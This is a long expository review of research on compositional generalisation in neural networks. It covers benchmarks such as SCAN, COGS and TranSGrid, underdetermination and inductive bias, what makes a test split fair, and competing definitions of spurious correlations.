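The first row rules out the size of the training data as the cause, since a training set with 60% more sentences than the original gave no better accuracy. As another check, the added tenses increase variety without introducing a new kind of noun phrase, and the 4-point gain from them is well within the variation between runs.

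#### Words and structures compared directly

English has fewer ways to build a noun phrase than it has nouns, so Moisio and colleagues made the direct comparison on SCAN. They extended it with three levels of structure and held out one constructor at each. These were the verb "jump" at the lowest level, "opposite" at the middle level, which combines a verb and a direction in a certain order, and an invented word at the highest level, which puts three whole phrases in a new order. The network saw each held-out constructor only in one very simple command, as with "jump" in the original SCAN.

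They then created 120 training sets with different numbers of other constructors at each level: up to 90 extra verbs, 90 extra verb-phrase patterns and 16 extra reorderings. The training sets were about equal in size, and the researchers trained 14 transformers on each. At all three levels, accuracy rose from about 0–3% with little diversity to between 60% and 90% with a lot. The curves for words and structures did not differ significantly.

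Whether networks can use a familiar word in new combinations may depend on how many similar words they learn from. They succeed with "hedgehog" in COGS, which has about 400 other nouns, but fail with "jump" in the original SCAN, which has only three similar verbs. Their failure with a single word suggests that transformers are not simply good with words and bad with structures.

The effect of adding verb-phrase patterns depended on the number of extra verbs. With only 10 extra verbs, adding 90 patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, it lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%. Because the size of the data was fixed, adding patterns left fewer examples of each.

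#### A conflict with compound divergence

These results contradict the idea that compound divergence measures how difficult a test is. Adding constructors to the training data raised accuracy as well as both divergences. The ten-question example shows how adding training data can raise both divergences. Suppose we add ten training questions with two new verbs, five for each question pattern, and leave the test unchanged. Each test compound's share of the training data falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so the compound divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.21. The atom divergence rises from 0 to 0.15 because the test lacks the new verbs.

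The test set now diverges more from the training data by Keysers and colleagues' measure, but the network also has more evidence that verbs are interchangeable. In their experiments, higher divergence mostly meant that the test contained more unfamiliar combinations. The same divergence score can therefore occur with a harder test or with better training data.

#### How far the result reaches

The evidence is strongest for the most artificial data. With natural English constructions alone, the COGS score did not rise above 73%. On SLOG, greater diversity and a simpler logical form together raised the average score from 27.7% to 47.7%. The score for nouns with a prepositional phrase in subjects rose from nearly zero to about 35%, but the score for nouns with a relative clause in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Some gains did not come from diversity. In questions like "Whom did a boy return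 a jacket to?", models put the symbol for the unknown person in two places in 63% of cases when the logical form followed the word order of the sentence, and in 18% when it followed the order in which the grammar builds the meaning.

Moisio and colleagues think that the gap between words and structures is probably insignificant for transformers trained on real text, which has far more kinds of noun phrase than any of their datasets, but they didn't test this. They also used one set of training settings per experiment, and results often varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy typically levelled off before 100%, so they do not claim that diversity would make transformers as systematic as people. But the 0% accuracy on COGS is no longer proof that transformers cannot generalise to new structures.

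### Finding the parts instead of following them

In SCAN, the command specifies every action and its order. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) argues that this removes much of what makes recombination difficult. In the paper's own task, TranSGrid, the model is given two six-by-six boards of digits and has to find a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. Each of the ten kinds of action shifts a row or column, swaps neighbouring rows or columns, or rotates a block of four digits. Any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct.

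The actions interact, because each one moves several digits and later actions can undo part of what earlier ones did. A three-by-three board of digits is enough to show this.

| Action | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 |
| Shift top row left | 2 3 1 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9 |
| Shift left column up | 4 3 1 | 7 5 6 | 2 8 9 |
| Shift top row right | 1 4 3 | 7 5 6 | 2 8 9 |
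| Shift left column down | 2 4 3 | 1 5 6 | 7 8 9 |

After four actions, only the digits 1, 2 and 4 have changed places. Someone who sees only the first and last boards can tell little about the row and column shifts between them. Qi and colleagues wrote twelve short sequences whose effects cancel in this way and used them to build test items.

They relate the task to three kinds of reasoning: deduction to work out the board after each action, induction to learn from examples how actions combine and cancel, and abduction to infer which actions could have led to the target. In their view, SCAN and COGS mostly test deduction, because the parts barely interact and the input already contains the plan.

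Seven transformers, with 1 million to 88 million weights, were trained on 30 million examples whose reference solutions had one to nine actions. The scores below are for the largest model. In the right-hand column, an item counts as solved if any of the model's eight most probable answers works.

| Test data | One answer | Any of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out items | 79.6% | 80.2% |
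| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| TranSGrid, hardest third | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| TranSGrid with actions on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| TranSGrid with all actions but the last supplied | 65.3% | 78.4% |

The hardest third has reference solutions of nine to twelve actions, so most of it also requires longer answers than any in training. But length does not explain the whole gap, because the ordinary held-out items also range from one to twelve actions, and the gap is present at lengths the models had trained on. This supports Qi and colleagues' objection to tests that simply use longer inputs.

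The last two rows test their argument about SCAN. When the actions affected separate parts of the board, the score returned almost to the ordinary level, which is good evidence that interactions between actions cause much of the difficulty. The recovery was less clear when the researchers supplied every action except the last, as a rough equivalent of SCAN's explicit commands. Qi and colleagues describe a return to roughly the ordinary level, but that holds only with eight answers, and with one answer the model was still 14 points below it. Eight attempts are also more generous when only one action is missing than when the model must produce a whole sequence.

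TranSGrid may test something other than systematicity. People can know exactly what each turn of a Rubik's cube does and still be unable to solve it. Similarly, a model that fails on TranSGrid may understand every combination of actions but be bad at searching for the right one. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the ability to understand related sentences, which SCAN comes closer to testing than TranSGrid does. Qi and colleagues define systematic generalisation more broadly, to include combining known skills to solve new problems.

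### Pretrained models

Unlike these small networks, large pretrained models are trained on much of the web. According to Moisio and colleagues, Ahmad Jabbar and others found in 2025 that pretrained models handled prepositional phrases in the subjects of COGS sentences without difficulty. Such phrases are common in ordinary English, so the structure is not new to these models even if the COGS training data omit it. Their success therefore doesn't show that they could generalise to a structure absent from all their training data.

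Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem combination leakage. It is broader than ordinary contamination because it occurs whenever the supposedly new combinations are in the training data, even if the test sentences are not. For LLMs, Xu and colleagues propose asking the model to write down the rule instead of dividing combinations into seen and unseen.

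In the task used by Xu and colleagues, a string of four letters determines a grid of sixteen cells. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are sixteen strings. The model sees all sixteen strings with their grids and must write a program that produces the right grid for each string. The program can list the sixteen cases, or it can define what each letter does and combine the results. Xu and colleagues score programs from 0 to 100, giving higher scores to shorter sets of rules and deducting points for errors. A program that lists every case scores 0 even if all its answers are correct, so the score distinguishes a lookup table from a rule when accuracy is the same.

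The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 and GPT-4o scored 0. The best score by any model was 30.4 when each letter controlled a column, and 10.0 when each letter controlled four random cells. The rule is equally simple in all three versions, so these models' scores depended heavily on how the parts were laid out. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works for any model that can write code.

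In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab move part of the work outside the network. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what text the model receives and what happens to its answers. In the harness they favour, the Recursive Language Model, a long input stays in a file. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh model call, and combines the answers.

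Researchers trained an open model of 30 billion weights on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but did poorly on the long versions. With the Recursive Language Model, scores on the long versions closely followed those in training. Training this system on a question-classification task also improved its results on a different subject, spam, where the task called for the same plan of labelling many short texts and then counting or comparing the labels.

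Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution", meaning that it receives a short, familiar kind of input even though the whole task is new. As evidence, they found that the main model's steps on long tasks often resembled its successful steps in training. Where they could check the answers to the pieces, they also found that these were about as accurate on long tasks as on short ones. A simpler harness did worse when the model had learned habits that only work on short inputs, such as writing out long lists by hand.

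These experiments vary length and subject matter rather than holding out combinations of words, as SCAN and COGS do. They also test a network together with the program it runs, so part of the systematic behaviour comes from ordinary code. A loop in a program handles its thousandth item exactly as it handles its first. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have been surprised that a network generalises well when it runs a symbolic program. The network still has to choose the right program, and in these experiments it learned to do that from short examples.

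## When the training data fit more than one rule

A network may fail on new combinations because it is bad at recombining familiar parts, or because its training data fitted another rule as well as the intended one. Every learner faces the second problem, because any finite set of examples fits many rules that disagree about other inputs.

### Four rules for two examples

Suppose every input has two features, A and B, each with the value 0 or 1. In the six sentence pairs about negation, A could be whether the sentences contradict each other and B whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The two features always agree in the training data. The input 00 has the label 0 and 11 has the label 1, so exactly four rules fit the data.

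| Rule | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Together, the four rules give every possible pair of answers to 01 and 10, so the training data do not determine either answer. Neither more training examples of 00 and 11 nor a test on those inputs would distinguish between the rules.

More generally, n such features allow 2ⁿ inputs and 2^(2ⁿ) rules. Once a learner has the labels of k different inputs, 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules still fit. With ten features there are 1,024 inputs, and a learner that has the labels of 1,000 of them is left with about 16.8 million rules (2²⁴). For each of the 24 unseen inputs, exactly half of these rules output 0 and half output 1.

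The same reasoning limits what a test can establish:

1. Any finite set of examples fits many rules.
2. A test eliminates only the rules that get at least one of its questions wrong.
3. If the test leaves out some inputs, at least one rule agrees with the intended solution on the whole test and differs from it elsewhere.
4. So no finite set of scores singles out the intended solution, unless the test covers every possible input.

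With only four possible inputs, testing 01 and 10 would show which rule the model had learned. But no test can cover every input in a natural language, because sentences can always get longer.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some fixed future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

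"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the vocabulary we start with. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and means blue if examined before the date, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

The same thing happens with the two binary features. Let D be 1 if A and B agree and 0 if they differ. For a learner that receives A and B, "answer with B" is as simple as "answer with A". For a learner that receives A and D, "answer with B" becomes "answer with A if D is 1, and with the opposite of A if D is 0", which looks as contrived as "grue". Every training example has D = 1, just as every emerald examined so far was examined before the date. The data do not show which description is natural. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented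 Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) similarly argue that, for a network, whether a rule counts as simple always depends on how its weights encode rules.

### Inductive bias and other replies

Real learners favour some of the rules that fit their training data over others, and these tendencies are called inductive biases. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the example of a learner that is told a blue triangle is a "blick". The learner will conclude that "blick" means "triangle" if it tends to generalise by shape, or "blue object" if it tends to generalise by colour.

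Probability theory shows how much depends on them. Let h and g be two rules that fit the training labels perfectly, so that both give the labels a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | data) / P(g | data) = P(h) / P(g).

An ideal learner's preference between the two rules is therefore the same after training as before.

Noam Chomsky used this kind of reasoning in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which concerns how children learn grammar. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the argument as follows. The language that children hear is finite and noisy and fits many possible grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this, so children must have biases specific to language.

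The last step goes beyond underdetermination, which shows only that children have some bias. McCoy and colleagues note that other researchers have explained the same behaviour by a preference for simple rules, statistical patterns in what children hear, or their knowledge of meaning.

Inductive bias explains how learning is possible, but it is reassuring only if it favours the intended rule. A bias towards single words would lead a network to the negation rule. Researchers can also argue that they need to eliminate only the plausible rules, which they can write tests for. This assumes that the rule the model follows is among those they thought to test. Alternatively, they can call a rule right if people would learn it from the same data. This assumes that people agree with one another, and that a person and a network can start from the same data.

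### Questions about newts and yaks

An experiment can make the competition between rules visible by training a network on deliberately ambiguous data and then testing it where the rules disagree. McCoy and colleagues used one of Chomsky's own examples, turning English statements into questions. "The newts do see my yak" becomes "Do the newts see my yak?" Two rules produce this:

- MOVE-MAIN moves the auxiliary of the main verb to the front. It depends on the hierarchical structure of the sentence, that is, on how words form phrases inside other phrases.
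- MOVE-FIRST moves whichever auxiliary comes first, so it depends only on the order of the words.

The rules turn "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" into different questions. MOVE-MAIN gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?", while MOVE-FIRST gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?" In training, the network had to copy such sentences but never had to turn them into questions. McCoy and colleagues trained each type of network 100 times from different random starting points and checked whether the first word of the question was the main auxiliary.

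They then repeated this with a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the verb agrees with its subject. A rule that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "swim". The table shows how often the median run followed the hierarchical rule.

| Network | Questions | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (GRU), no attention | 1% | 4% |
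| Recurrent (GRU), location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| Recurrent (LSTM), location-based attention | 5% | 0% |
| Recurrent (SRN), content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| GRU with brackets around phrases in its input | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, with correct trees | 99% | 94% |

GRU, LSTM and SRN are types of recurrent unit, the part that updates the network's state after each word. Attention lets the network use its states for all the input words, weighted by position alone or by both position and content. A tree-shaped network combines words in the order given by a sentence's grammatical structure, which the researchers supplied.

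Two of the recurrent networks formed questions as if they had a bias towards hierarchy, but they followed the nearest-noun rule on verb tense. Something else must therefore explain their success with questions, and McCoy and colleagues do not know what it was. A test designed to separate two plausible rules can still leave other explanations open. Most networks also produced hardly any complete questions that matched either rule, even when they got the first word right. The tree-shaped network with correct trees got the complete question right 69% of the time.

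Small design details changed the result. A GRU keeps the values in its state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has values with no such limit. When McCoy and colleagues added a limit to the LSTM, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%. They suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and so to rely on word order. Results also varied by chance, with scores on questions ranging from 17% to 90% across runs of the SRN with content-based attention.

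Despite their biases, the GRU without attention and the tree-shaped network both reached 100% accuracy on the first word when the training data included questions that fit only one of the two rules, whichever rule that was.

#### Networks with a stack

Later researchers found conditions under which networks generalise hierarchically without being given the tree. DuSell and Cotterell list pretraining on large amounts of text, training on the meanings of sentences, and continuing to train long after the i.i.d. score has stopped improving. They were looking for a network that could generalise this way from the sentences alone, without any of these conditions.

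They added a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Stacks are a standard tool for analysing grammar because they keep track of unfinished phrases. A program reading "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" can store the unfinished main sentence, process "who don't fly", then return to the main sentence. Their most flexible version, the nondeterministic stack, follows at once all possible sequences of storing and removing items, each with its own weight, so it need not settle on one analysis of the sentence.

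DuSell and Cotterell trained networks on 100,000 examples that fit more than one rule, then tested them on 10,000 where only the hierarchical rule gives the correct answer. One network with a stack produced the complete correct question 32% of the time on average, whereas networks in earlier work typically scored 0%. Transformers with nondeterministic stacks did best across several tasks, including German questions and English passives. A stack therefore gives a network a limited bias towards hierarchy.

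### Grammar against surface features

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether pretraining changes a model's bias. It introduces 20 ambiguous classification tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalisation. In the task below, the linguistic feature (A) is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature (B) is whether the sentence contains "the".

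| Use | Sentence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | 1 | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | 0 | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | 1 | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | 0 | 1 |

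This is the two-feature example with real sentences. Warstadt and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature, A, on the test sentences. The score is 1 if the model always follows A and −1 if it always follows the surface feature, B. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because a model could get about 0 by guessing or by learning "A and B" or "A or B", each of which gives the same answer to every test sentence.

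They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa. They had pretrained 12 of these on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and the other was the published RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. After fine-tuning on purely ambiguous data, only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic features with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface features. The others mostly followed the surface features.

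In control tasks with a single feature and nothing competing with it, nearly all of these models did almost perfectly, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the linguistic features. During pretraining, models therefore seem to learn to recognise grammatical features long before they learn to rely on them.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training examples with ones whose labels only the linguistic feature predicts. This measures the strength of a bias by how much evidence it takes to overcome it.

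| Words in pretraining | Share of such examples at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | already under way at 0% |

When only 0.1% of the training examples contradict the surface rule, a model that abandons the rule is responding to very few examples. The trend among the 12 smaller models is good evidence that more pretraining text changes the bias. The difference between those models and RoBERTa-base is weaker evidence, because RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, while the others had only Wikipedia and books.

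The bias also depended on which features were in competition. Most models ignored sentence length even without extra evidence, but they strongly favoured capitalisation over grammar. So results from one pair of features can't establish that a model prefers linguistic rules in general.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (October 2026) places the ambiguity in the text that a language model first learns from. The researchers used a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find Wikipedia sentences that support a hierarchical rule over a linear one. For each of English, German, Russian and Japanese, they made two training sets of equal length, one without these sentences and one in which they replaced some of the others. The researchers can attribute differences between the resulting models to this evidence rather than to the amount of text, provided that the parser and their criteria catch nearly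 all the relevant sentences.

### When a test is fair

A network that fails on an ambiguous test may have had too little evidence. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to rule this out. They consider tasks that a learner can solve in steps along a tree, as in arithmetic, where each step applies a function to the results of earlier steps. Their baseline learner receives the tree and the correct result of every step in the training data. It only memorises each function's output for each combination of arguments. They call a division into training and test data fair if this learner then solves the whole task.

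The simplest example uses logic, with T for true and F for false. The sign ¬ reverses a value, and ε leaves it unchanged. The sign ⇒ means "if … then", and gives F only for T ⇒ F. The example has eight sentences, and four are enough for training.

| Training sentence | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

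For the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the baseline learner looks up ¬T in the third row and gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F in the first row and gets F. It can evaluate the other three test sentences the same way, so the split is fair. Training on 00 and 11 and testing on 01 and 10 is not fair, because a learner that memorised the training data would have no entry for either test input.

The underdetermination argument still holds for a fair split. A learner that memorised the four training sentences whole would also fit the data, and could give any answer to T ⇒ ¬T. The split determines a single solution only for a learner that already follows the tree structure, so the definition of fairness includes an inductive bias.

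Geiger and colleagues used the definition to build a fair NLI task with more than 10²⁶ possible examples. Standard networks failed to generalise as required. Only networks designed for the task, which combined matching parts of the premise and hypothesis, did well, though not perfectly. Missing combinations in the training data cannot explain those failures.

#### Names and prepositional phrases in COGS

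Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, apply the idea to two cases from COGS. In the first, the name "Paula" occurs only by itself in training, and the model must then handle it as a subject or object. In the second, the structural case, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, and the model must then handle them on subjects. A small transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the first case and, as in earlier work, 0% on the second.

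They argue that the case with "Paula" requires only one inference. Paula's logical form has the same format as those of other names, which occur as both subjects and objects, so the model can conclude that Paula works like them. It can't make the same inference about prepositional phrases, because none of them ever occurs in a subject in the training data. The data fit both the rule that prepositional phrases can go in any noun phrase and the rule that they belong only in objects.

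Languages do contain restrictions of this kind. English allows "the cat is sleepy", "the sleepy cat" and "the cat is asleep", but not "the asleep cat". A learner that assumed "asleep" works like "sleepy" would be wrong.

Jabbar and colleagues tested their explanation on ReCOGS, a version of COGS with revised logical forms, by removing evidence from the easy case and adding it to the hard one.

| Change to the training data | Tested on | Before | After |
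|---|---|---|---|
| Paula's logical form looks like a verb's | Paula as subject | 92% | 3% |
| | Paula as object | 81% | 19% |
| No name ever occurs as a subject | Paula as subject | 92% | 22% |
| | Paula as object | 81% | 40% |
| Phrases with "beside" also occur in subjects | prepositional phrases in subjects | 4% | 87% |

The model therefore depended heavily on such clues. T5, a pretrained model with 220 million weights, scored 76% on these phrases without changes to the ReCOGS data, presumably because its pretraining text included similar phrases in ordinary English. Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the case is ill-posed for a network trained from scratch. They recommend that researchers use pretrained models or build in the missing assumption, for example that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase. Test designers should also say which clues in the training data lead to the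 right answer.

Two analyses from 2026 support the distinction without relying on the same kind of network. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) trains no model. It checks which COGS test sentences the training data cover once a learner treats certain categories as the same. In the five cases where a word occurs only by itself in training, as "Paula" does, the training data cover every test sentence only if the learner groups words into classes. Other cases require the learner to treat different argument positions, such as subject and object, as equivalent. The analysis identifies the assumption each case requires, which is more informative than judging the case fair or unfair.

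*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system based on a grammar in which each phrase combines with a neighbour on a particular side. It scored 100% on all 18 lexical cases in COGS but 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects. The paper attributes this failure to the training data, which never show the required combination on the left of the verb. The failure is therefore not limited to small transformers.

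### Whether people generalise where the data do not decide

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, reject the demand that training data determine which rule is correct. They consider ambiguity essential to such a test because it reveals the learner's bias. Evidence that people generalise from equally limited data had been missing.

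In one experiment, researchers taught English-speaking adults a language of eight invented words, with the verb first, then the subject, then the object. Participants watched short videos of shapes hitting each other and typed descriptions. In the 20 training examples, the language's one adjective, which meant "blue", described only grammatical objects. The test included videos in which the subject was blue.

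Of 68 participants, 26 learned the training examples perfectly, and they put the adjective on the subject in 88% of their answers to the new kind of video. They may have relied on English, which also allows "the blue star" as a subject. In a second experiment, the adjective described a shape that cracked because of the collision. English has a construction for an object that changes, as in "the man wiped the table clean", but no matching one for a subject that changes. The 55 successful learners still gave the expected answer 68% of the time. Nearly half did so consistently, while seven never put the adjective on a subject.

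Most of these learners extended the pattern, but seven did not. Those seven had also found a rule that fitted everything they had seen, and if human behaviour is the standard, it is hard to call that rule simply wrong. The percentages also exclude everyone who failed to learn the training examples, more than half of the participants in each experiment.

Jabbar and colleagues object that adults arrive "in a highly pretrained state", with a lifetime of language and practice at learning from a few examples. They also doubt that the second experiment ruled out the influence of English, since participants may have meant something like "the broken circle hit the triangle". Both objections are reasonable. The experiments show what adults do with ambiguous data, but not that a learner with no other experience should do the same. Kim and Smolensky also tested adjectives instead of the prepositional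 phrases in COGS, because only 10% of participants in their pilot studies could learn a language with such phrases.

Moisio and colleagues side with Kim and Smolensky and argue that the definition of fairness is too strict. By that definition, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair, and researchers could never expect a model to handle a new structure. Yet people can understand a sentence whose subject is a long, elaborate phrase of a form they have probably never encountered. Moisio and colleagues also point out that Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness but then call it a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues accept that the condition is sufficient but deny that it is necessary.

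They think the experiments by Jabbar and colleagues show only that the structural cases tested are harder than the lexical ones. Adding "beside" to subjects makes the task easier by turning it into a lexical one, but this does not show that the original task had no right answer.

The best evidence against requiring fairness is their own result on type diversity. The split was unfair by the definition, because the memorising baseline would have had no entry for a prepositional phrase in a subject, but the other kinds of noun phrase gave the transformers enough indirect evidence to generalise. This result does not answer the objection to the original COGS split, whose training data contain little such evidence. In *COGS* (2020), Kim and Linzen concluded that better results would require a stronger structural bias than transformers and recurrent networks have, but more varied training data also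 improved the transformers' results.

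## What makes a correlation spurious

When training data fit several rules, researchers usually attribute the unwanted rules to spurious correlations. They agree on many examples but not on what the term means. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

Three examples show how the definitions differ. In film reviews, the word "amazing" is more common in praise than in complaints. In a collection of restaurant reviews, those about pizza might be mostly positive because the reviewers happen to like pizza. In SNLI and MNLI, hypotheses with "not" are often contradictions. The table shows roughly whether each correlation counts as spurious under four definitions.

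| A link between a feature and a label is spurious if … | "amazing" and praise | "pizza" and praise | "not" and contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| the feature alone gives any information about the label | yes | yes | yes |
| the feature predicts the label, but changing the feature would leave the label as it is | no | yes | no |
| adding the feature would not always produce the label | slightly | yes | yes |
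| the link holds in the training data but not where people will use the model | seldom | probably | depends on the new data |

### When one word should give no information

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the strictest of these definitions. Let y = 1 mean that a review is positive and xᵢ = 1 that it contains word i. A competency problem is a task in which

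p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1/2 for every word i.

With three labels, as in NLI, each label would have probability 1/3. Gardner and colleagues argue that all complex language understanding tasks are competency problems, so they count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

Their reason is that context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" may follow "far from", or the writer may be sarcastic, and a competent speaker accounts for this. They accept that "amazing" really is more common in positive reviews and that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately can make good use of this. But they think the correlation reflects how often people use certain phrases, and that a model relying on it has not shown that it understands how language expresses sentiment.

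#### How biased writing produces an artefact

Gardner and colleagues model the collection of data as a process with rejections:

1. A person draws a review from an unbiased distribution, where half of the reviews with "amazing" are positive.
2. If the review contains "amazing" and is negative, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again.
3. The person keeps every other review.

They do not claim that people really write this way, only that the results resemble those of human bias. Let f be the share of reviews with "amazing" in the unbiased distribution. On any draw, the person keeps a positive review with the word with probability f/2, and a negative one with probability f(1 − r)/2. Among the reviews with "amazing" in the finished dataset, the share of positive ones is therefore

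p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = (f/2) / (f/2 + f(1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

Without bias (r = 0), this share is 1/2, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. If the person rejects one in five negative reviews containing "amazing", r is 0.2 and the share is 1/1.8, or about 0.556.

To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with 0.5. For a word that occurs n times,

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

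A large z means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With r = 0.2, z can be expected to reach 5 when √n = 5 × 0.5/0.0556 = 45, which is after about 2,000 occurrences. The observed share varies around 0.556 with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. (The paper prints this variance with an extra square, apparently by mistake, since for unbiased data the printed formula gives 1/(16n) and the paper's own test uses 1/(4n).)

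| Occurrences of the word | Expected share of positive reviews | Typical variation | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.6% | ±5.0 points | 1.1 |
| 2,025 | 55.6% | ±1.1 points | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | 55.6% | ±0.4 points | 15.7 |

Collecting more data in the same way makes the artefact easier to detect but does not reduce it. A model can also exploit the artefact on an i.i.d. test set, because the test data have the same bias.

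#### The words of SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with 1/3 as the unbiased share. With so many words, some would look biased by chance, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training examples with "nobody" that are contradictions and 13 that are not, which gives the word a z of about 68, far above the threshold.

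Many other words exceed the threshold because they are common. The words with the highest z are "for" and "to" for "neutral", and "there" for "entailment". A word that appears with one label 35% of the time instead of 33.3% reaches a z of 5 after 20,000 occurrences. Earlier researchers had ranked words by how strongly each predicted a label, so they missed most of these slight but reliable deviations.

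To test whether models learn correlations between single words and labels, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model, ALBERT-base, one word as the premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. They compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with each label with 50 that were weakly correlated with it. The strongly correlated words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points more for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. These inputs are unlike ordinary sentence pairs, so the model may treat the same words differently in context, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. But the small effects of many words could add up, which may help explain why classifiers can label most of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone.

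### When changing the word leaves the label unchanged

"Amazing" and "pizza" have the same status under the statistical definition. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" also leaves the sentence just as positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it less positive.

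Eisenstein makes the difference exact with a small grammar. Each sentence names a dish and gives a verdict on it, such as "was delicious", and only the verdict determines the label. A number α controls how closely dishes and verdicts go together. With α = 0.6, the shares of the four kinds of review are:

| | Positive verdict | Negative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 = 40% | (1 − α)/4 = 10% |
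| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 = 10% | (1 + α)/4 = 40% |

On the causal definition, a correlation is spurious when a feature is informative about the label but changing the feature would not change the label. Eisenstein calls the second condition counterfactual invariance. For example, 80% of the reviews about pizza are positive (0.4/0.5), but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence leaves its label unchanged. The correlation between "pizza" and positive labels is therefore spurious, unlike the one for "delicious".

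The reverse is also possible. Suppose that reviewers negate half of their adjectives, so that four verdicts are equally common.

| Verdict | Label |
|---|---|
| was delicious | positive |
| wasn't delicious | negative |
| was disappointing | negative |
| wasn't disappointing | positive |

Each word now occurs in one positive and one negative verdict, so no single word gives any information about the label. The label still depends on both words, because changing either reverses it. Neither definition therefore implies the other, since a feature can be informative even if the label doesn't depend on it, and uninformative even if the label does.

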